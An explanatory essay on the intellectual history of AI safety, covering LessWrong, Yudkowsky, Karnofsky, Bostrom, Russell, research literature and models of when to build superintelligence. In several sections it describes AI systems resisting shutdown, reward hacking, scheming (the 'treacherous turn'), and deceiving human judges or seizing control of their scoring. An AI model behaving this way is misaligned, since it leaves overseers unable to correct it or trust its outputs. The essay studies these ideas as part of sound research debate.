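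The Singularity Institute also set up a separate group to teach rationality. Yudkowsky advertised for someone to write its curriculum in January 2012, and by May it was called the Center for Applied Rationality, according to the *Timeline of the rationality community*. It taught mostly through in-person workshops. The LessWrong Wiki attributes the site's decline after about 2013 to the centre's work, the growing community around San Francisco and the departure of leading writers to their own blogs. LessWrong dates its peak to 2011–13 and its low point to 2016–17. Part of the decline resulted from successful recruitment, because people who had met through the site now had other work to do.

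The institute's annual conference, the Singularity Summit, reached people who might never have read the blogs. At the 2009 Summit in New York, Yudkowsky spoke on "Cognitive Biases and Giant Risks". He described the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed story more likely than a plain one, even though adding details can never make a story more likely. The reporter for The New Atlantis (2009) objected that a story can be more plausible without being more probable. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who supported the institute, valued the Summit as a place to spread these ideas, according to a transcript published by GiveWell (2011). Many speakers were far more hopeful about AI than the hosts. Contacts made at the Summit later helped launch DeepMind.

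Effective altruism became the broadest route into AI safety. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell in 2007, met several rationalists that year, including Shulman and Michael Vassar, who later became president of the Singularity Institute. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016), he recalls that they had unusual ideas about doing good, but that altruism did not seem central to their community. They pointed him to Bostrom's essay "Astronomical Waste", which argues that someone who wants to maximise total well-being should above all reduce existential risk. If the future could contain 10^15 people, cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million would save a billion lives on average.

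Charity was a rare subject on LessWrong until 2010, when the site published an article on giving generously and effectively and held a contest for the best essay on efficient charity. Two organisations now central to effective altruism, Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours, began operating full-time in 2012, and by 2013 the movement's name was widely used. Its members already wanted to do as much good as possible, so advocates of AI safety only had to persuade them that working on it was the way to do so.

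It is much harder to say how many readers took up AI safety as a result. LessWrong had more than 15,000 page views a day at its peak, but page views don't measure career changes. In the site's 2023 survey, 28% of respondents called themselves effective altruists. This is a large overlap, but it doesn't show which group people joined first, and some probably found LessWrong through effective altruism. The survey also missed people who had read a few essays and left, who were the least likely to have been influenced. A survey of people who now work on AI safety could show how many had read LessWrong, but not how many readers had stayed in their old jobs.

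### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, examined the argument in "The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea", published in October 2010. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies also carried the essay. The Singularity Institute had helped fund OpenCog, his attempt to build AGI, in 2008, and for a time he held the title of director of research at the institute. He wrote the essay after commenters on his blog told him that building AGI without a proof of its safety was practically the same as killing everyone.

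Goertzel agreed that AGI could wipe out humanity, but he rejected the claim that it very probably would unless its makers first had something like a proof that it was safe. He said he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and never found the case set out clearly, so he reconstructed it himself. Its premises were that a mind picked at random would probably not care about people; that human values are fragile, so an AI with roughly human ones might soon lose them; and that an AI of a certain ability would probably improve itself very suddenly, and the result would probably not respect people's right to exist. He thought the conclusion followed, but he found only the first premise reasonably plausible.

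He replied that human values had changed throughout history and taken many forms, which suggested that they were robust. He expected a sudden takeoff only after an AI had clearly matched a very intelligent person, and thought progress to that point would be fairly gradual. He also doubted that anyone could prove an AI safe. Nobody knew how to define "safety" as a precise mathematical goal, and he suspected that any intelligent system with realistic computing power would be partly unpredictable. He proposed to build simple systems, such as artificial toddlers and robot maids, study how they behaved, and let humanity decide what to do next.

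Goertzel's complaint about the missing argument was fair, since a reader had to assemble it from hundreds of posts. His answer about values is less convincing. Yudkowsky's main worry was that programmers would fail to give an AI the right values in the first place, and Goertzel's remark that nobody could define safety precisely supports that worry. Goertzel's plan to learn from early systems is much closer to what AI developers now do than a proof in advance. But the plan depends on people being able to stop if the results are bad, and he wrote in the same essay that humanity would never voluntarily halt technological progress.

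The institute kept talking to Goertzel. Its executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, opened a published exchange with him, *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), by listing views they shared. Both thought that involuntary death was bad, that technology could prevent it, and that humanity was on a dangerous course.

### Karnofsky's objections and his change of mind

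Karnofsky's criticism mattered more because donors followed his advice. In June 2010 he wrote on GiveWell's blog that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the subject (GiveWell, 2010). He still advised against giving to the institute. He explained why at length in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, which he posted on LessWrong (Karnofsky, 2012).

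He first asked readers to suppose that the institute had built a superintelligence and believed it had proved the machine's goal to be Friendly, and that a hundred of the world's best-qualified people had checked the proof. He still put the chance of catastrophe above 90% if anyone switched the machine on. He argued that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them, and he cited Wei Dai's point about how security proofs fail in cryptography. If he was right, work on Friendly AI might increase the danger by encouraging people to launch such a machine.

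Karnofsky preferred what he called a tool, such as Google Maps, which scores many routes and shows the user the best one but does not drive the car. In his description, a tool and an agent both calculate which action would do most to maximise some quantity, given the data. An agent then carries out the action, whereas a tool explains the action and its likely results to a person, who decides. He thought nearly all existing software could work as a tool, and that a very capable tool could help people solve the safety problem before they built an agent. Yudkowsky had argued in 2008 that even a machine that only answers questions needs goals to decide how to think, but Karnofsky found this too vague to count as a reply.

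He also thought the institute's picture of the future was too specific, because lesser AI systems might change the world so much that any theory written in 2012 would be useless. He saw an over 90% chance that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be irrelevant or unimportant.

The rest of the essay was about the institute as an organisation. A theft in 2009 had cost it $118,803, about 22% of that year's budget. It published little research, had few impressive endorsements, and seemed to believe that its members reasoned better than other people. Karnofsky had read most of the Sequences and enjoyed them, but he did not accept them as evidence of better reasoning, since someone can write good essays about basketball without being able to play. He feared that the institute responded to disagreement by doubting the critic's rationality instead of re-examining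 its own case. This was an early version of the criticism that the movement was insular.

LessWrong's members welcomed the criticism. Karnofsky's post became the site's most-upvoted article up to then, according to the Alignment Forum's page *Holden Karnofsky*. Muehlhauser, who had read a draft, replied that the complaints either were correct or had never been clearly answered in writing, and that the institute was working on both problems. Yudkowsky answered the argument about tools in a separate post that June. One difficulty with Karnofsky's proposal is that people would have to rely on the program's own summary to judge a plan they might not understand.

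By 2015 Karnofsky had changed his mind about the danger. In 2016 he told Open Philanthropy's readers that he had relied heavily on experts' silence. He had thought that some specialists would have endorsed the institute's argument if it were sound, so they probably had strong objections that they had not bothered to publish. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked on AI and found that many of their colleagues had not thought about the question or feared looking foolish if they raised it. When Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014, he expected AI researchers to ignore or dismiss it. Instead, many people praised it, and Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, agreed that there was a real problem. None of the critics Karnofsky read used his argument about tools. A conference on AI risk in early 2015 convinced him that the hidden objections did not exist.

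He had also learned more about the technology. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward, and he now thought this might make agents easier to build than tools. His tool had also depended on people being able to inspect its reasoning, but deep learning, which trains large neural networks, made it very hard to see how a system reached its answers.

His reversal is good evidence that experts had neglected the subject, but weaker evidence for the institute's original plan, because he accepted the problem but kept his doubts about a machine that has to work perfectly the first time. He also shared a house with Nick Beckstead, who had worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, and he acknowledged that his changing social circle had played a part in his reversal, which he thought was minor.

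In 2016 Karnofsky announced in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that Open Philanthropy would make AI risk a major priority. He now considered effective altruists the people most likely to have thought hard about such unusual questions. Open Philanthropy began looking for grants that would help their community grow, and Beckstead led the work.

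## What AI safety owes to LessWrong and what it owes to others

*The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a Transformer article on the field's distance from universities, traces modern alignment research to Yudkowsky's work. He published *Creating Friendly AI* eight years before LessWrong opened, so the claim that AI safety came from the site cannot be literally true. The claim makes more sense if "LessWrong" means the whole circle around him, including the Singularity Institute and Overcoming Bias. Even then, it combines several claims, because a field can take its ideas, vocabulary, institutions and workforce from different places.

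### Warnings before 1970

In 1951 the British mathematician Alan Turing predicted that thinking machines would soon outstrip people and that "we should have to expect the machines to take control". Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes another warning Turing gave that year, in which he supposed that people might keep such machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments.

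I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing during the war, took both thoughts further. In 1959 he argued that a good enough machine could design a better one and so set off an "explosion" of progress. He thought the result might be utopia or extermination, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people. In 1970 he explained why having a power switch might not be enough. The machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and later replace them with robots, so people would have to watch its "motivation". Good wanted an association to study the problem, and hoped for a thorough discussion of safeguards by 1980. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline that appeared on LessWrong in 2012, collects these passages. Good also wanted such a machine to be built. Gizmodo points out that people who quote his 1965 paper usually omit its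 first sentence, in which he wrote that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that learning machines find strategies their designers did not foresee and act faster than people can follow. He started from an existing draughts program that could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. By the time anyone understands what a machine is doing, he reasoned, it may be too late to stop it, so its makers must be sure beforehand that they have given it "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". A bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles. A machine trained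 on war games with badly chosen rules might win on points and destroy the country it was defending.

Runaway self-improvement, machine takeover, mistaken goals and the failure of the off switch had all been described in print by 1970, but little came of them. *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023), a survey, credits Wiener with raising the concern and finds that essentially no research followed for decades. Good's influence on the rationalists is easy to trace, because Vinge built on his intelligence explosion and Yudkowsky built on Vinge. For Wiener, the only evidence is a resemblance between his ideas and theirs. The LessWrong timeline matches old passages to modern terms, and anyone who looks for predecessors this way will usually find some. One commenter complained that the timeline left out the sceptics.

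Credit is harder to assign for the years just before LessWrong. According to the timeline, the Extropian mailing list, which began in 1991, was where people first proposed many ideas that Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Goertzel later published. Its early discussions were private, so nobody can now say with confidence who thought of what.

Yudkowsky's circle contributed persistence and a more exact way of stating the problem. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) dates the change to the 2000s, when writers began to describe AI systems as agents that maximise expected value. Nate Soares of MIRI and his colleagues later examined the off switch in these terms. If a system expects less value from being shut down than from carrying on, it will try to stop people from pressing the button, and if it expects more, it will try to make them press it. Even a system designed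 to be indifferent has a reason to take large risks and force a shutdown whenever the gamble goes badly. Researchers call the missing property *corrigibility*, meaning that people can reliably correct the system. Good had seen the difficulty, but Soares and his colleagues stated it as a problem other researchers could try to solve.

### Bostrom's *Superintelligence*

Nick Bostrom gave these ideas an academic home at his Oxford institute, which ran from 2005 until April 2024, according to his website. His 2014 book, *Superintelligence*, collected a decade of arguments, and Burden and colleagues think the publicity around it may have contributed to the later growth in research and funding.

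The paperclip example takes the book's reasoning beyond Wiener's bottle factory. A superintelligence told to make as many paperclips as possible might turn the Earth into a factory. Asking for exactly one million paperclips and then a shutdown might not help, because the system can never be completely certain that it has counted correctly. Each recount makes it slightly more certain, so it may convert the planet into equipment for counting paperclips. Bostrom called this *perverse instantiation*, meaning that the system achieves the stated goal in a way nobody wanted. Wiener's factory owner goes bankrupt but can still close the factory, whereas Bostrom's machine has a reason to prevent anyone from shutting it down.

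Some of the material in *Superintelligence* came from Yudkowsky. Its abstract asks whether people could construct a "seed" AI, a term Yudkowsky had used in his plan of 2000, and the book discusses his coherent extrapolated volition as a possible goal. Other parts came from Good and Omohundro, and the orthogonality thesis was Bostrom's own formulation. Yudkowsky had also borrowed from Bostrom, relying on his ranking of existential risks in 2001. The two groups were in regular contact. A LessWrong member commented under the timeline that he had joined a workshop on the planned book in 2011. On the Alignment Forum, *Nick Bostrom's book Superintelligence*, by Yudkowsky and others, recommends the book as an introduction to the basics of alignment theory. Bostrom is therefore not a fully independent source, but he could reach academics who would never have read a blog.

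### Russell, Puerto Rico and "Concrete Problems"

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, came to AI safety by his own route. In 2000, the year the Singularity Institute opened, he and Andrew Ng published algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning, which infer from observed behaviour what reward it serves. In a 2016 version by Russell and three colleagues, a person and a machine both work for the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is, so the machine has to treat the person's actions as evidence. This resembles Yudkowsky's 2001 proposal that an AI should keep refining its idea of what is good, but the methods of the 2016 version came from mainstream machine learning. Russell knew Yudkowsky's work by then, and the third edition of his textbook with Peter Norvig, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, had already discussed Friendly AI.

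Most AI researchers stayed out of the discussion about AI safety. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) attributes this to the "AI winters", when broken promises ruined the field's reputation and researchers learned to prefer rigorous results to predictions. In January 2015, the Future of Life Institute organised a conference in Puerto Rico that brought many of them into the discussion. It also convinced Karnofsky that experts had no hidden objections. Belfield writes in *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) that the conference led to a research agenda and an open letter that more than 8,000 people signed. He treats this as activism by AI researchers, alongside their campaign against autonomous weapons, which began in 2013. He does not present the rationalists as the cause of this activism, though Tallinn, one of their main donors, had co-founded the Future of Life Institute.

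"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" followed in June 2016. Its six authors, among them Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Paul Christiano, described accidents that might happen with ordinary machine learning, and used a cleaning robot as their example:

- **Negative side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because that is the fastest way across the room.
- **Reward hacking:** it earns its reward for seeing no mess by covering its camera.
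- **Scalable oversight:** its owner has no time to check every decision, so it must learn from occasional feedback.
- **Safe exploration:** it may experiment with mopping, but must never try a wet mop on an electrical socket.
- **Distributional shift:** habits it learned in an office become dangerous in a factory.

A researcher could work on any of these problems without believing in superintelligence. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, say the paper turned the concerns of Bostrom and Yudkowsky into a technical programme. They link side effects to the paperclip machine, reward hacking to Yudkowsky's scenarios of deceptive systems, and oversight to supervising superintelligence. They don't link exploration or distributional shift to such concerns, and machine learning researchers had their own reasons to study both. Reward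 hacking also looks much like Wiener's war game.

### Two studies of the research literature

In *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh tested the assumption that AI safety is mainly about existential risk. In November 2023 they searched two academic databases for AI papers with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They found 2,666 papers and added 117 more by following citations from eleven influential works. After reading them for relevance, they kept 383 and sorted these by the kind of risk each addressed. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as mislabelled training data that makes a classifier unreliable. The smallest of the eight groups, on undesirable behaviour, contained the papers about corrigibility and superintelligence.

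The review is good evidence that a large body of safety research does not depend on the rationalists' argument. Its exact proportions are less informative, because a search for "robust" will find many papers on noisy data, and because the review left out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where much of the research that does depend on the argument appears. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge this limit.

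Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also argue that AI safety extends an older engineering tradition. Aircraft designers and nuclear engineers had long studied how complex systems fail, and programmers had developed formal verification, a way of proving mathematically that software meets its specification. AI researchers adopted formal verification directly. For much of the rest, they show that the concerns are similar, which is the same kind of evidence that links Wiener to Yudkowsky. Similar concerns don't establish influence, since a researcher who makes an image classifier more reliable may never have read about aircraft.

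Roytburg and Miller studied who works with whom in AI safety and in AI ethics, the study of harms such as bias and unfair treatment. They used keywords and a language model to find 6,442 papers on these subjects among 102,329 from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They counted 2,874 as purely safety, 2,959 as purely ethics and 609 as mixed. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. Chains of five or fewer co-author links connected 16.9% of pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the field labels at random.

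The separation between the fields is real, but some of the figures exaggerate it. Roytburg and Miller stress that the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest routes between the fields. With shuffled labels the figure is still 52.9%, so it mostly reflects a few people writing a great many papers. In addition, 51% of the authors in the network covered both subjects to some extent in their work.

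Neither study can settle where AI safety began. The data in *Mind the Gap!* start in 2020, and two groups may work apart because they now have different conferences and funders, whatever their origins. *Mind the Gap!* does say that the safety tradition "originates with philosophers like Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky", but this is in its background section and is not something it measured.

### Vocabulary, institutions and workforce

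AI safety's debt to LessWrong is clearest in its vocabulary. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which is critical of the AI safety community, notes that the community grew up mainly outside universities and has its own terminology. Some of that terminology has since entered academic research. The keywords that Roytburg and Miller used to find safety papers include "corrigibility", "shutdown problem" and "tool AI", the last of which Karnofsky had popularised in his 2012 post on LessWrong. They also cite an Alignment Forum post for the difference between outer and inner alignment. But they chose the keywords themselves, so the list shows that specialists recognise these terms, not how often specialists use them. The phrase "Friendly AI" has largely disappeared. Other terms came from outside LessWrong. Good named the intelligence explosion, and the mathematician John von Neumann spoke of a technological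 singularity in the 1950s.

The institutions have more mixed origins. MIRI came first, and many researchers still publish on LessWrong and its offshoot, the Alignment Forum. Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in August 2016. Belfield's list of new groups from those years also includes the Algorithmic Justice League and the AI Now Institute, which belong to the ethics tradition. The rationalists and effective altruists mattered more as funders. Transformer reports that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to advanced AI. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a guide for mathematicians who want to enter the field, lists it among the main grant-makers, along with the AI Security Institute, a British government body.

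The evidence about the workforce is the weakest. Transformer says that many of the most prominent researchers credit Yudkowsky's essays or his Harry Potter story with their decision to join, but it gives no count. Ethnographers whose research Princeton CITP summarises also name web forums and career advice among the community's core sites. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, 70.9% of whom worked in academia. They had 4.4 years' experience on average, so a typical respondent started long after LessWrong's peak. The survey did not measure what drew them to the work. It recruited mainly through a conference that mixes the two fields, and would have missed many people at companies and small nonprofits, where LessWrong's readers are more likely to work. Yudkowsky's influence on an early and now senior generation seems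 well supported, but there is too little evidence to estimate what share of other researchers he influenced.

### How far current methods descend from the early theory

Developers now train language models partly by *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r that predicts their choices. In the usual formula, the probability that someone prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). If A scores one point higher, that probability is about 73%. Developers then adjust the language model so that its answers get higher scores.

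*AI Alignment* (2023), a survey, traces reinforcement learning from human feedback to Knox and Stone's work in 2008 on using human judgements to train programs. Christiano and colleagues applied the method to deep learning in 2017, first in simulated robotics, and others extended it to language models. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) traces it further back, to Wiener's cybernetics, because the training reduces the gap between what a system does and a target. The technique thus owes little to Yudkowsky, but safety theorists influenced why some people developed it. Christiano was already working on the alignment problem, and learning from human judgement offered a way to avoid having to write human values into a program.

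Interpretability, the study of how a trained network reaches its answers, also has two origins. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh point out that researchers in "explainable AI" had studied the question since the rise of deep learning. Safety researchers later took it up under the name *mechanistic interpretability*, hoping to detect bad goals. Transformer quotes language researchers who complain that the newcomers "reinvent" existing methods.

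The early theory survives most directly in evaluations, which test models for dangerous abilities or behaviour. METR, a leading evaluator, began as a project of Christiano's Alignment Research Center. Some evaluations look for "scheming", in which a model hides its aims until it can act on them. That idea appeared in Thomas Ryan's 1977 novel *The Adolescence of P-1*, and Bostrom called it the "treacherous turn". Critics quoted in Transformer warn that a close-knit group that expects to find scheming may read too much into its results. Evaluations also depart from the early theory. Yudkowsky planned for a first version that nobody could correct, but a test is useful only if people can act on what they learn.

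Researchers also revised the theory. Burden and colleagues describe scenarios by Christiano in which many systems gradually take on important work with slightly wrong goals, such as reducing reported crime rather than crime itself. People eventually lose control without any obvious turning point or sudden takeover by a single machine. The researcher Ben Garfinkel argued that the range of possible minds is a poor guide to the ones people will build. An aeroplane with 100 windows has 2^100 arrangements of open and closed windows, and engineers choose the only one in which every window is closed. Developers might likewise select the rare designs that do not seek power.

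### Whether the new methods miss the central problem

In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that any superintelligence built with current methods would be uncontrollable and would cause human extinction. On this view, the field has become good at shaping what systems visibly do, but has stopped paying attention to what a very capable system would be trying to achieve. For example, training from human feedback rewards answers that people approve of, but Burden and colleagues explain that a sufficiently advanced system could earn more approval by deceiving its judges or taking control of the scoring.

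*Agentic Safety* raises a related objection that doesn't rely on Yudkowsky's forecast. It grants that such training works well for a fixed model, but argues that an agent that can change how it learns may also change whatever the training put in place. In 2004, Yudkowsky thought that preventing this was the hardest task.

The gap described in the objection is real, but MIRI's research did not fill it either, and the newer methods at least produced systems that people could study. Garfinkel adds that understanding what people intend is part of being capable, so a highly capable machine is less likely to badly misread its instructions. This is a better answer to the fear that a machine will misunderstand people than to the fear that it will understand them and not care. If AI improves gradually, developers may see dangerous behaviour in weaker systems and correct it. But Burden and colleagues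 warn that the ability to deceive might still appear suddenly, with little warning in the systems developers had tested.

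## Why someone can fear advanced AI and still want it

MIRI wants to halt progress towards superintelligence, but would call it "an enormous tragedy" if humanity never got there. Its leaders hold both positions because they expect great benefits from a safe superintelligence, almost certain death if companies build one soon, and better odds of a good outcome after a long halt.

People who agree about the benefits of advanced AI can still disagree about what to do. Those who put the risk at 1%, or who think waiting would not reduce it, have a reason to hurry. But accepting any risk makes sense only for someone who expects some benefit.

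### A hope inherited from transhumanism

The Extropians hoped that technology would give people longer lives and greater minds, and people who now oppose each other still share that hope. MIRI expects a safe transition to bring "unprecedented levels of prosperity". In *Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described possible gains in medicine, neuroscience and economic growth. He wrote that he focuses on the risks because they are "the only thing standing between us" and a fundamentally positive future. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

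Davis (2026) describes Amodei's hopes as "a soft transhumanism" in an essay also called *Machines of Loving Grace*. Amodei himself complains that people discuss radical futures in too "sci-fi" a tone, with talk of uploaded minds and space exploration. He also had personal reasons to want cures, having begun as a biologist looking for treatments for diseases that had affected his family.

The influence is easier to trace in Nick Bostrom's work. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) cites Robert Freitas's 1999 book *Nanomedicine* for the idea that tiny machines might let doctors halt and reverse ageing. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) cites both the same book and Amodei's 2024 essay when it discusses rejuvenation.

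### Why "Astronomical Waste" puts safety before speed

Bostrom's 2003 paper begins as an argument for haste and ends as an argument for caution. Its steps are these:

1. An advanced civilisation could support an enormous number of people among the stars within its reach.
2. Their lives would be worth living.
3. A good life counts for as much however many other people exist, and whenever it takes place.
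4. Each year of delay therefore loses an enormous amount of value, because stars burn while nobody uses their energy.
5. An existential catastrophe would lose all or nearly all of that value for good.
6. Any delay that people could realistically cause would last years or decades, whereas galaxies last billions of years.
7. Even a slight reduction in the chance of catastrophe therefore matters more than arriving sooner.

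Bostrom estimates the loss from delaying space settlement using the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, which he assumes has about 10^13 stars. If each star could support 10^10 people, the supercluster could hold 10^23 people at a time. Dividing that by the roughly three billion seconds in a century gives more than ten trillion potential lives lost for every second of delay. If minds could run on computers powered by the stars, the loss would be about 10^29 lives per second. On these numbers, bringing space settlement forward by one second would do more good than any ordinary charity.

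Comparing the delay with the lifetimes of galaxies reverses this conclusion. Suppose the resources will last a billion years and people use them at a steady rate. A year's delay then loses one billionth of the total. Cutting the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point saves one hundredth of the total, as much as ten million years of delay would lose. Bostrom puts the figure at over ten million years.

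The argument depends heavily on the third step. Bostrom says it holds even if only a significant part of what matters adds up this way, and even with some discounting of the future. But the discount would have to be tiny. If value shrank by 1% for each year of delay, cutting the risk by one percentage point would justify only about one year of delay.

The paper also does not establish that delaying AI would make humanity safer. Wars and engineered diseases could destroy humanity during the delay, and AI might help prevent them. Yudkowsky made this argument in his 2000 plan. Someone who thinks these dangers are worse than the danger from AI can therefore treat "minimise existential risk" as a reason to hurry.

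Bostrom also considered the view that only people who are alive now or will exist anyway matter. On this view, extinction is bad because it cuts lives short, by perhaps 40 years on average, and the trillions who would never be born do not count as a loss. But if AI could greatly extend life, anyone who died before it arrived would miss an immense benefit. Someone who holds this view must weigh the risk that a catastrophe kills everyone against the near certainty that many people will die of old age during the wait.

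### A simple model of delay

Let the future be worth 1 if superintelligence goes well and 0 if it kills everyone. Building now carries a risk p0, so it is worth 1 − p0 on average. Waiting T years changes the risk to p1, but a share d of the value disappears each year. Waiting is better when

(1 − p1)(1 − d)^T > 1 − p0.

The risk figures in this example are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose building now carries a 20% risk and waiting would lower it to 10%. For d, we can use the share of living people who die each year. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year out of a little over eight billion, which is roughly 0.75%.

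Building now is worth 0.80. Waiting ten years is worth 0.90 × 0.9925^10, or about 0.835, so waiting is better. Waiting 20 years is worth only about 0.774, so building now is better. Waiting and building now are worth the same at between 15 and 16 years. This assumes that the second decade brings no further safety. If it cut the risk again, to 5%, a 20-year wait would be worth about 0.817, slightly more than building now.

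If d is almost zero, as it is for someone who thinks distant generations matter most, waiting is worth about 0.90 whether it lasts ten years or a thousand. With a loss of one billionth a year, waiting remains better than building now for more than 100 million years. Two people who agree about every risk can therefore disagree about when to build AI if one counts only the people alive today and the other counts everyone who might ever live.

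They can also disagree about whether waiting helps. If p1 equals p0, every year of delay is a loss. A badly managed delay might even make p1 higher than p0, for example if careful developers stopped and careless ones continued. The model leaves out, among other things, the pleasure people take in their lives during the wait. It also can't be applied over centuries when d stands for deaths among people alive today, since nearly all of them will be dead within about a hundred years.

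### Bostrom's 2026 paper on timing

In his 2026 paper, Bostrom works out in detail a case he had raised in 2003: someone who cares about existing people. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, and building superintelligence to surgery. The surgery might kill the patient tomorrow, but refusing it means a risk of death that builds up day by day. He rejects the comparison to Russian roulette because people who don't play Russian roulette are safe.

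In his first calculation, the only choices are to launch now or never. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, medicine might keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which is true for any x below about 97%.

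The highest acceptable risk is startlingly high because the calculation assumes 1,400 years of life. It would be 33% if superintelligence gave people only 20 extra years. It would also be much lower if doctors could achieve most of the same gains without superintelligence.

Bostrom then lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk by a fixed proportion each year. These are some of the best waiting times he finds:

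| Yearly cut in the remaining risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once |
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
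| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits make sense only when the danger starts high and research reduces it at a moderate pace. A short wait is enough if research is very fast, and if it is very slow, people die during the wait for little gain in safety.

The equations behind the table imply that people should launch once the risk has fallen to (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r), where m0 is the yearly death rate before launch, m1 is the rate afterwards, and r measures how fast research reduces the risk. Bostrom sets m0 at 1/40 and m1 at 1/1,400. If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, r is about 0.105 and the threshold is about 19%. It takes eight months to reach that threshold if the risk starts at 20%, and more than nine years if it starts at 50%. In both cases, people then accept nearly one chance in five that everyone dies. If research halves the risk every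 year, the threshold falls to about 3%, because waiting reduces the risk much faster.

Bostrom's death rate of 1/40, or 2.5% a year, is more than three times the 0.75% in the simple model above. At 2.5%, the ten-year wait would be worth about 0.70, which is worse than building now. He chose the rate because it gives an average of 40 remaining years, but it applies the same risk of death every year, whereas most people alive today will die decades from now. At his rate, 22% of people alive today would die in the first ten years, against about 7% at today's rate of 0.75%. Bostrom's model therefore overstates how many people would die during a short delay. The 0.75% rate understates how many would die during a long one, since today's population will grow older.

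The best date for superintelligence changes under further assumptions. If people value a year of life 3% less for each year they must wait for it, the distant centuries lose most of their value. With a starting risk of 50% and research that removes 1% of that risk a year, this discounting lengthens the best wait from nothing to 29 years. If life after superintelligence would be twice as good as life now, the best date is earlier in most cases.

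Bostrom also distinguishes the years before anyone can build such a system from a deliberate pause afterwards. He expects safety research to go fastest just after the system exists, when researchers can test it and use it to help with their work. They would soon solve the easiest problems, so in many of his scenarios the best pause lasts between a few months and a few years. His slogan for this is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The plan depends on developers being able to hold back a finished system, and Bostrom notes that the leading company is only a few months ahead of its rivals and that it may be hard to tell which company leads.

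Treating ageing without superintelligence would also weaken Bostrom's case for speed, more than almost anything else he considers. If people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, he thinks a wait of around 50 years for superintelligence might make sense, because most people alive now could expect to live to the end of the wait. He doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is.

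Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any policy, and he leaves future generations for later work. In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Haggstrom, a Swedish mathematician who had learned much of what he knew about AI risk from Bostrom, complains that this disclaimer lets Bostrom promote a reckless conclusion without having to defend it. Haggstrom also doubts that the model describes what people want. He thinks most people would find it mad to be asked what chance of an AI apocalypse they would accept in exchange for living to 1,000.

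Bostrom grants that few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining years or die at once, and he adjusts for this caution with a standard formula from health economics. In effect, a life of n years is worth n^0.74, so each extra year counts for less than the one before. But in a choice between 40 years and 1,400, with no discounting of later years, a 93% chance of immediate death is still worth accepting under this formula. Haggstrom's objection therefore still applies. People's choices about ordinary medical risks may be a poor guide to what they would risk for a life of 1,400 years, or to whether they would risk their grandchildren's survival.

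### Whether to build it, and when

Amodei has argued for building AI now, with care, but his view of what care requires has changed. In January 2026, *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) described the coming transition as "turbulent and inevitable" and recommended limited rules until there was evidence to justify stronger ones. By June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026), he thought the transparency laws and chip export controls he had supported were not enough. In September, he called for companies to make models more capable at a slower pace.

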